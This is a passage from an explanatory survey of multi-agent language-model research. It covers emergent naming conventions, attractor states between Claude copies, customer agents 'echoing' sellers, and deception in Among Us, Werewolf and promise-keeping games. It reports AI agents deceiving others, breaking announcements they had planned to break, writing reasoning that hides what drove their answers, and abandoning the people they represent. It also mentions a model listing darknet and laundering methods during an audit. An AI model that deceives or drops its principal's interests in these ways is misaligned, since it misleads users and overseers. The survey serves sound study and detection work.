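Larger groups can also develop conventions on their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly pairs agents, and each picks a name from a fixed list. Both are rewarded if they pick the same name. Each agent's prompt shows the choices and payoffs from its own earlier rounds, but not what the rest of the population is doing. The payoffs make this slightly more than a talk-only simulation, though agents can't spend them on anything.

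Populations of agents running on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, settled on a shared name under a variety of settings. Agents have reason to reuse a name that has worked before, so each success makes the name more common and more likely to succeed again. Very simple simulated players also settle on a shared name in mathematical versions of the naming game, so doing so doesn't require much social understanding.

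It is more surprising which names win. If the agents had no preference between two names, each should win about half the time. The researchers ran 40 populations for each of several pairs of names:

| Names offered | Winning name | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

The researchers count all four as collective biases. The evidence for the last one is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the other three.

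Some collective biases reproduce a preference that each agent already has. When Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli let agents choose from the whole alphabet, agents with no memory of earlier rounds already favoured A, and the populations settled on A. But the researchers also found biases in populations whose agents showed no preference when tested alone. This can happen if agents react differently to success with different names. An agent might choose M and Q equally often at first, but be slightly more likely to repeat M after it works than to repeat Q after it works. Over many rounds, that small difference can decide the outcome for the whole population. Testing agents one at a time, before they have any history, would not reveal it.

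### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment with almost no structure. It connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes the experiment. A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model.

In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages that stood for silence. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

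Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. According to Anthropic, nobody had intentionally trained the model to do this.

Anthropic gives the figure of 90 to 100% only for discussions of consciousness, and says "most" for the spiritual ending. Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the entire progression, which overstates Anthropic's finding.

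Anthropic also let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, which they usually did after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual phase.

Even in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one conversation, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by listing darknet nodes and methods for laundering cryptocurrency, and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open."

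Anthropic reported this in an assessment of the model's possible welfare, and said it was unclear whether a model's expressions of emotion are connected to experience. The conversations are better evidence of how the model behaves with a copy of itself than of whether it feels anything.

### Customers who start to sell

Agents can also lose track of whom they represent, even when they have a clear role and an opponent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired customer agents with agents selling hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent's prompt told it to maximise its own score. In one conversation, a customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted. The paper defines this behaviour, echoing, as abandoning an assigned identity and taking on the partner's.

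These agents also had tools for tasks such as checking room availability and making bookings, so the experiments go beyond talk-only simulation. But the agents exchanged only messages, and a judge model checked those messages for echoing. On a sample of 150 conversations, the judge agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time.

Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to about 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations in every kind of sale, while GPT-5 stayed between 2 and 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply deals. Echoing occurred at turn 7.6 on average, but earlier in GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, the two models that echoed least.

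About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. A company that counted only completed sales wouldn't notice the problem, because a sale can go through even if the customer's agent has stopped bargaining for the customer.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried several remedies for echoing. Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that don't, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests, and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue, reduced echoing slightly in some models.

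The most successful remedy was to make agents fill in two fields on every turn, one for their role and one for their message. With this format, the rate of echoing was 9%. The researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because they found that Gemini models couldn't combine the format with tools. The 9% therefore excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that echoed most, so comparing it with the average for all models would exaggerate the benefit.

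### How conversations end in newer models

Newer Claude models no longer drift into spiritual bliss, but most of their open-ended conversations still become repetitive by the end. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* compared several generations of Claude, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The table gives the most common topic and a typical ending for three of the models.

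| Model | Most common topic | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Blissful affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Trading single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations. This can't be compared directly with the 90 to 100% from 2025, which counted every conversation that turned to consciousness at all. In both sets of tests, Claude Opus 4 and its close relatives were unusually drawn to the subject.

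In one Mythos Preview conversation, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One said it would let the other have the last word, the other thanked it, and the exchange continued with a turtle emoji. This closely resembles the loops Li and colleagues saw in gpt-3.5-turbo three years earlier, although Mythos Preview is far more capable. In some of the newer conversations, the copies began by inventing a small project, but Anthropic found that this structure faded within a few turns.

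Other companies' models have their own habits. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of a model, started with a prompt such as "talk about anything". Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to start building things. One pair drafted and repeatedly revised a "Growth Contract", and asked each other for the personal details needed to complete it, which neither had. Both behaved like assistants waiting for a client, though the conversation had none. This evidence is anecdotal, and the author says in a comment on the LessWrong version that they did not run many seeds (separate random runs).

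Ko and Geiping measured such tendencies more systematically by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They represented the meaning of each reply as an embedding and removed the part due to the topic. Debates between copies of the same model began in a region shared across models, then moved towards a different area for each model. The same pattern appeared when neutral instructions replaced the opposing roles.

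To show that these areas are distinct, Ko and Geiping use the following score for each model:

separation = (average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies) / (average squared distance of the model's own final replies from their centre)

The paper treats a score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models whose final replies were scattered in the same way would score 2. All eight models in the comparison scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four of them scored below 2.

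Other evidence from the study is more convincing. When the researchers repeated some of the debates with three different seeds, the models returned to similar areas. The models also had recognisable styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model rated Claude Haiku at 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself. Qwen 3.5, the next highest model the study singles out, scored 0.116.

### Why it happens, and what researchers have tested

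One explanation is feedback. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a small bias can grow as the conversation continues. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests that Claude has a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss, which builds up when two copies keep responding to each other. If a theme became 10% more prominent with every message, it would be about 17 times as prominent after 30 messages. A theme can't keep growing like this in a real conversation, but it can eventually displace everything else.

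Feeding a model's output back to it can produce repetition even without a conversation. Ko and Geiping cite 2025 work by Wang and others in which a model paraphrases a text, then repeatedly paraphrases the result, until the text eventually alternates between two versions. The model has no partner to please, so politeness can't be the whole explanation for loops.

To test whether an agent's partner helps to amplify its habits, Ko and Geiping had models debate a different model instead of a copy of themselves. On average, two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together when they debated each other than when each debated its own copy. The effect varied by pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart.

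Some models influenced their partners more than others. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would with its own copy and 1 means that it ends where its partner usually does, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Haiku's partners also began commenting more on the conversation itself, which supports the idea that agents pass habits to each other. But the models also moved off the line between their usual endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between them, into areas that neither model's habits would have predicted. This makes it hard to forecast what will happen when different models interact, as on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in early 2026.

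A second explanation is that assistant training rewards agreement, because developers commonly train models on human ratings and people tend to like being agreed with. This fits the drift in opinion simulations and could help explain echoing, which was more common among customers than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the business's side of such conversations, in which case a customer agent that starts offering packages is returning to the role its training favours.

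But not all trained assistants agree with their partners. When debating their own copies, Nemotron scored 0.837 out of 1 for agreement and Grok 4.1 scored 0.123. When different models debated each other, GPT agents told to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive, while Grok kept its strongly supportive position. These experiments mostly compare finished models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides their assistant training. Comparing the same model before and after that training would test its effect more directly.

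Changing the persona or instructions has mixed effects. Prompting for confirmation bias was enough to split Chuang and colleagues' agents into camps, but firm instructions to represent the customer didn't stop echoing. In a 2024 study by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, cited by Ko and Geiping, agents kept to their personas less consistently when their instructions encouraged debate.

A third explanation is that nothing in a talk-only simulation contradicts the agents or ends the exchange. The best evidence that the lack of an ending matters is Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 4, in which an option to leave usually prevented the spiritual phase. Li and colleagues' code phrase also gave agents a way to end the exchange. This suggests that some of the strangest endings arise because the program requires another message after the agents have run out of things to say. It doesn't explain the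 differences between models, such as why Claude Opus 4 filled the remaining turns with Sanskrit and GPT-5.2 filled them with contracts.

Claude Opus 4 reached the spiritual state in most of the free conversations, but in about 13% of the automated safety tests, where it had a task. The task may not be the only reason for the difference, because in at least some of those tests Claude was talking to an auditor rather than to a copy with the same freedom.

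Access to facts isn't enough to keep an agent in its role either. In the echoing experiments, many customer agents ended up speaking for the seller even though the agents could look up information such as prices and stock. Such information can be used to correct an agent's mistake about the price of a room, but it doesn't include which side the agent represents.

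## Private thoughts and public statements

The customer agents in the echoing experiments lost track of which side they were on. Other researchers have tested whether agents can remember their side while hiding it from everyone else. The program can use a thought action to prompt an agent for its plan before it speaks, so researchers can compare the plan with what the agent then tells the others.

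In the earlier example, a ledger could show that agent A never paid B the credit it had promised, but not whether A ever meant to. If A had privately written "I'll promise the credit and then keep it", the researchers would have some evidence that A never meant to pay.

### One round of a hidden-role game

In a hidden-role game, the program secretly gives a few players a goal opposed to everyone else's. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves kill villagers at night, and all the players vote during the day on whom to eliminate. *Among Us* is a similar video game set on a spaceship, where crewmates carry out repairs while impostors try to kill them.

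*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a text version of the game of the same name, with five crewmates and two impostors. Players move between rooms until somebody reports a body or calls a meeting. They then hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eject. Each agent is prompted to write a summary of its memories, a "Thinking Process" and an action, in that order.

The table shows an invented round. White, an impostor, has killed Green.

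| Step | White (impostor) | Red (crewmate) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Was alone with Green in Electrical; earlier saw Orange go to Weapons | Found Green's body in Electrical; earlier saw White heading there |
| Thought, private | "Nobody saw me. I'll get them talking about Orange." | "White was close by and is changing the subject." |
| Statement, public | "Orange went to Weapons. Has anyone seen them since?" | "I saw White heading to Electrical before I found the body." |
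| Vote | Orange | White |

White's statement is closely based on a real one by an agent running on Llama 3.3, which had just written that its priority was to "blend in and avoid suspicion". Everything White says may be true. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore distinguish lying from deception. They define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, meant to mislead others for advantage. The votes then show whom the other players believed.

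Moves, killings and votes change the recorded state of these games, so the games aren't talk-only simulations. Researchers can check an agent's statements against this record of its actions, as well as against its thoughts.

### Hoodwinked

An early version of this experiment had no separate step for private thoughts. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), agents searched a locked house for a key while one of them tried to kill the rest. After each murder, every survivor made a statement and voted on whom to banish. In one game, Sally said she had seen Lena kill Bryce. Lena, who had done it, replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally was trying to frame her.

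Discussion helped the innocent players overall. When GPT-3.5 played every role, the players banished the killer in 32% of games without discussion and 43% of games with it. With Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, discussion raised the rate from 33% to 55%. But discussion also misled some Curie agents that had witnessed the murder. The share of them voting for the killer fell from 82% to 70% when the killer had a chance to speak, while GPT-3.5 eyewitnesses always voted correctly.

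O'Gara also compared killers running on four OpenAI models, all playing against the same innocent opponents. Players banished the more advanced killer less often in 18 of 24 comparisons. The more advanced models were about as likely as the others to kill in front of a witness, so O'Gara attributed their success to more persuasive discussion.

The more advanced model did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons. These included all 16 between a GPT-3 model and either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but only two of the other eight, which compared the two GPT-3 models with each other or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The results show a large jump between two generations of models in 2023, but they don't show that each improvement in a model made it a better deceiver.

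### Do stronger models deceive better, detect better, or both?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model two ratings, one for its games as an impostor and one for its games as a crewmate. They used the Elo system, which chess players use. Before each game, the program estimates an impostor's chance of winning:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I) / 400))

Here I is the impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the program updates the impostor's rating:

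new rating = I + 32 × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 facing crewmates who average 1500 has an expected result of 0.64, so it gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. The crewmates' "Detection Elo" works similarly.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, had much higher deception ratings than the other models. Their detection ratings were no better than those of older or smaller models. Newer models also tended to be better impostors, but not better crewmates.

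However, both ratings measure winning, which depends on more than deception and detection. Impostors can win by choosing a good moment to kill, and crewmates can win by finishing their repairs without catching anyone. An agent is also one of two impostors but one of five crewmates, so its skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate. Detection ratings would therefore tend to bunch together even if models differed as much at detecting as they do at deceiving.

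Counting votes is a more direct way to measure detection. In the Werewolf games of *SocialGym* (2026), 77% of GPT-5-mini's votes on the village side were for a werewolf, compared with 76% for GPT-4o, 67% for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for Gemma3-27B. Random voting would have scored about 40%. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't, so their near tie fits the earlier finding. But each model cast only about 150 votes, and chance could explain the gaps between the four. The votes also include those of the Seer, a villager who can learn other players' roles at night.

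*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing roles in this way. It estimates each model's skill separately for each role, with the Seer apart from ordinary villagers, because a model's raw win rate also depends on which role it draws. The estimates come from about 31,000 eight-player Werewolf games among leading models of February 2026.

On this evidence, stronger models are usually better at winning by deception. It is less clear whether they are also better at detecting it. The 2025 ratings showed no improvement, but they measure detection only indirectly, and the vote counts in *SocialGym* are too small to settle this. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates the two skills more cleanly, with one test of whether an agent can work out hidden roles from a conversation and another of whether its messages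 change how the group votes.

### Vague statements and outright lies

Impostors in the game Among Us may rarely need to lie outright. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with agents running on Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. They used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive statements by type, and it classed 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal wording that misleads, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. None of the types reliably predicted who would win.

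Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages false statements but doesn't discourage vagueness, or even rewards it. This is plausible, but the equivocation label may also include ordinary vagueness. In one of their examples, a player says it was near Storage but "didn't really see what happened", which an innocent player who saw nothing would also say. Equivocation was the most common label for crewmates as well as impostors. The study also used a single, fairly weak model, so it provides little evidence about how stronger models deceive.

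Text games also leave out deception by behaviour, such as pretending to repair a machine in view of others. *Lies We Can See* (2026) adds this by moving Among Us into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft.

### Plans to break a promise

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares private thoughts with public statements, but gives no agent a hidden role. Groups of five agents played simple economic games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action after hearing everyone's announcements.

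In one game, five diners split a bill. If everybody orders the cheap meal, each earns 3 points. If one agent switches to the expensive meal, it earns 6.8 and the other four drop to 1.8. If everybody switches, each earns only 2. An agent therefore always gains by ordering the expensive meal, and it also gains if its announcement persuades the others to order the cheap one.

Shi and colleagues counted how often an agent's action differed from its announcement. They then calculated how many of these differences the agent had already planned:

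premeditation rate = (broken announcements that already differed from the private plan) / (all broken announcements)

In the diners' game, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time, and it had planned more than 90% of these breaks in advance. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. There it usually planned to do what it announced, then acted differently after hearing the other players.

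The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Behaviour could also change within a game. Every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round of the diners' game, but only 6% did in the second round, after they had seen the results.

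Even a planned false announcement can be harmless. In the diners' game, Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements about as often as GPT-5.2 agents, but in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. Llama agents announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned an average of 2.99 points, and nobody in their groups lost anything by the false announcements. Looking only at the gap between plan and announcement would make the two models seem equally deceptive.

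### Can a written thought reveal a motive?

Agents write thoughts because they are prompted to, so a thought action is not necessarily a record of why the agent acted. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's game, the impostor's prompt includes an instruction to think very carefully about its strategy for winning. A scheming thought may be text the model generates to fit the impostor role, just as a grumpy remark in TinyTroupe may come from a grumpy persona.

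Shi and colleagues' prompts also make plans and actions more likely to match, because they include the private plan when the agent makes its announcement and again when it chooses its action. An agent that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" reads this again just before ordering. The plan may well influence the action, but a high premeditation rate doesn't show that the model made the plan for the reasons stated in it. Shi and colleagues warn that the plans may not reflect the model's internal computation, and describe their measure as self-reported premeditation.

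A thought action also differs from the reasoning that a reasoning model produces before it answers, because the thought is part of the answer and follows a format the experimenter requested. A reasoning model playing an impostor may therefore write its reasoning first and then a "Thinking Process" in its reply, and the two may disagree. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies such differences between reasoning and answers in models whose weights are public.

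A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied later in 2025 that reasoning can still be highly informative, especially when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps.

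These percentages depend partly on the method. A person, or more often another model, has to judge whether the reasoning mentions what actually influenced the answer, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that the results are sensitive to the classifier used. The 25% therefore shouldn't be applied to Werewolf or compared with a figure from another study. Agents in games can still give reasons that leave out the real influence. An agent might vote for Orange because Orange comes first in a list, but write a thought about Orange's suspicious movements.

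If an agent plans a false statement in its thoughts and then makes it, the plan is evidence of deception, since it at least predicted what happened. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may still have been influenced by something it didn't write down.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso looked for deception inside the model using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while processing text. They trained the probes on honest and dishonest examples from outside Among Us, then tested them on detecting deception in the game. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.984 on spoken statements, even without the accompanying thoughts. Across all actions, most of which were not speech, it scored 0.653 without the thoughts and 0.948 with them.

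This suggests that researchers can find signs of deception in the model's computation without reading its written thoughts. But in these games, deceiving and being an impostor almost always went together, so the probe may have detected the role instead of the deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception the model doesn't put into words. Its Among Us data label separately whether a player is an impostor and whether the player's statement is false given what it knows. However, the data leave out statements that mislead without being false, so they can't show whether a probe would catch White's remark about Orange.

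A simpler approach is to ignore thoughts and compare words with actions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) does this in a sustainability game by checking what agents declare against what they do next. This method doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself, but it can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind. It can also reveal when a model refuses a request in writing but carries it out through tool calls.

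### Ability and inclination

Models playing impostors unsurprisingly deceive, because an impostor that tells the truth about everything will lose. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise this objection to their own work and reply that the game measures a model's ability to deceive rather than its willingness to do so in a given situation. They also note that they give the agents only the rules, with no examples of deceptive tactics, so the agents have to devise their own.

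The reply is partly sound, because knowing whether a model could deceive people is useful even if it has never tried to without being asked. But ratings that measure only ability can't support the claim that reasoning models are more inclined to deceive. The ratings may not fully capture ability either, since a model could deliberately play badly, and models have probably read about Among Us and its tactics during training.

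The crewmates in the same games run on the same models as the impostors, but they almost never lie, so *Telling FIBS* had to create all 1,616 of its examples of lying crewmates by instructing the model to state a particular falsehood. The impostors' lies therefore come largely from the role and not from a general habit of the model. But crewmates have little to gain by lying, so their honesty doesn't show what the models would do if lying helped them.

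Roles in which deception is useful but optional are more revealing. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) has agents label their own deceptive statements. The Doctor is on the villagers' side but may want to hide its role from the werewolves. As the Doctor, GPT-4.1 labelled none of its statements deceptive after the first day, Llama labelled 20 to 33%, and DeepSeek's rate swung between 0 and 100% from round to round. The rules were the same for every model, so they can't explain these differences alone, though the models may also differ in what they label as deception.

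The economic games used by Shi and colleagues come closer to testing whether agents are inclined to lie, because no player has a role that requires lying. But the prompt tells agents to maximise their own outcome and asks separately what they will do and what they will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a judge model reads the reasoning behind each broken promise and rates how aware the agent seems of deceiving. This could help separate deliberate deception from carelessness, but the written reasoning may omit the real cause of the broken promise.

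Agents have also made false statements outside such games, including false claims of poverty in Emergence World. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* has a setting that controls whether the prompt tells agents about deception, which offers one way to test how far the instructions are responsible. If agents make as many false declarations without being told about deception, the prompt's mention of it can't be the explanation.

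## 2023 to 2026: giving speech consequences inside the simulation

Agents playing crewmates in the game Among Us almost never lie, perhaps only because lying wouldn't help them. To find out what agents do when dishonesty would benefit them, researchers need a program that records what agents gain from each choice. Server records had already proved useful in Smallville, where they distinguished the agents that attended a party from those that had only expressed interest. Since 2023, researchers have built many simulations in which agents still talk but can also fish, vote, trade or give energy away.

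### When costless talk can be believed

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. "I will send you 1 credit" is cheap talk if the sender can keep the credit without penalty. Whether the listener should believe it depends on what the sender would gain by breaking its word.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses several games in which two agents each choose between two moves. Two of them, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, show how much the payoffs matter. The table gives the points one agent earns, with the two moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect".

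| What happens | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent says "I'll cooperate" and its partner believes it and cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, the agent then earns 5 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so talk can help the two reach the best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns 3 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. The partner learns nothing from the promise there, because honest and dishonest agents would both make it. The partner has some reason for doubt even in the Stag Hunt, because an agent that has decided to defect still earns more if its partner cooperates.

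Repeated play can give agents a reason to be honest, since others may stop cooperating with an agent that breaks its word. The study therefore has pairs play ten rounds without telling them how many there will be. Some pairs exchange messages before each round and others don't, but the payoffs are the same for all. The study's conclusion, given in its title, is that cheap talk stabilises play.

This theory is about players who pursue their own payoffs, which language models may not do. Vezhnevets and colleagues state that agents in Concordia, their simulation library, are not rational utility maximisers. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a model's honesty depends on its interests.

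### Do agents keep their promises?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* defines the incentive to break a promise as follows, assuming that everyone else keeps theirs:

incentive = (best payoff from breaking the promise) − (payoff from keeping it)

In the diners' game described earlier, an agent that has promised to order the cheap meal earns 3 points by doing so and 6.8 by ordering the expensive one, so its incentive to break the promise is 3.8 points. Across six games and nine models, agents broke 56.6% of promises. The rate was nearly the same in groups of three and five. With most models, agents that broke a promise didn't acknowledge it in their written reasoning.

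But the researchers in this study assigned every announcement instead of letting the agents make their own promises, so that each model would face the same situations. A model that ignores a sentence about what it has supposedly announced may just be choosing the best move, which would also explain why it doesn't mention a promise.

Shi and colleagues had agents write their own announcements, and the results only partly fit the theory. In the lowest-effort game described earlier, agents gain by agreeing on an effort level and keeping to it. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in that game, and GPT-5.2 broke its word in 15.3% of cases, its lowest rate in any game. Contrary to the theory, Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group turn up, where honest announcements could have helped agents avoid a crowd.

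Agents often became more honest with experience. In a game where agents contribute to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% by the end. They didn't necessarily become generous, since an agent can also keep its word by announcing that it will contribute nothing. In a fishing game, Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 95% to 41%. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the group, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to over 30%, possibly because it learned that others would volunteer.

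In groups that combined different models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. As a result, some earned less than others from the first round, and the gaps lasted for all ten rounds. A model that deals honestly with its own copies may therefore still do badly, or do harm, when grouped with other models.

### A referee or fixed rules

Researchers can give actions consequences in two ways. One is to use a language model as referee, as Concordia does with its Game Master. According to *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), the Game Master writes an event statement for each attempted action, and the simulation treats that statement as what happened.

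Suppose a lake holds 20 fish and Alex tries to catch 30. The Game Master might write that Alex caught all 20. If Alex tries to bribe the warden instead, the Game Master can rule on that too, even though nobody planned for bribery. But its rulings depend on what its training makes plausible. If bribes usually work in the stories it was trained on, they may usually work at the lake, and the researchers would be measuring the Game Master's biases along with the agents' behaviour.

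The other way is to write the rules in ordinary code. Alex can then enter only a number of fish, and the same number always has the same effect. This makes it much easier to run a group twice with one thing changed and attribute any difference to that change.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used fixed rules to test whether agents could share a resource without destroying it. Their simulation, GovSim, gives five agents a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, and the program carries them out and publishes them. The agents then talk, and the remaining fish double:

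next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 per agent, and the stock returns to 100. If each agent takes 12, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, which is too little for everyone to take 12 in the third month. The group catches 160 tons in total, instead of the 600 it could have caught over the 12 months. All the agents want to avoid this, but each gains in the short run by taking a little more than its share. The fishery therefore combines the shared interest of the Stag Hunt with some of the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

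The researchers also built two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each version five times per model. A run counted as survival if the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
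| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Four of the eight models that never survived, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, took all 100 units in the first month of every run.

Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussion for the four best models, and overuse of the resource rose by 22%. However, their measure of overuse is a poor guide to how long the resource lasts. Llama-3-8B scored only 20% although it destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, while Qwen-110B scored 47% and its resource lasted much longer. The result therefore shows that discussion limited the agents' catches, but not how often it prevented collapse.

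Talk may have helped by correcting mistakes as much as by building trust. When models chose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. In a group, one agent that works out the limit can tell the rest. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups survived four months longer on average. They present this as moral reasoning about what would happen if everybody did the same, but the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, so they no longer had to calculate it.

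Agents that can only talk cannot stop a member that ignores them. When a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### What newer models do

Those experiments used models from early 2024. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and again found that large models could sustain the fish stock and that small ones failed without the added sentence. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3, a strong newer model, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong models could lead weak ones to behave more sustainably.

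Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse*, tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. With a lake of the original size, 72.5% of groups still had fish and at least one active agent after 12 rounds. This is higher than GPT-4o's 53%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Rehm's agents each had to catch 7 units a round or starve, and he used only the fishery, where Piatti and colleagues' models had done better than in the pasture or the river.

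Better reasoning doesn't guarantee better cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by doing so. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which reasoning models were less willing to pay to punish free-riders and more likely to free-ride themselves. In Rehm's hardest fishery, by contrast, extended reasoning raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps agents see their own interests. Agents in the 2025 study gained by letting others pay, whereas an agent in Rehm's fishery would starve along with everyone else.

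### The same group with and without the power to make laws

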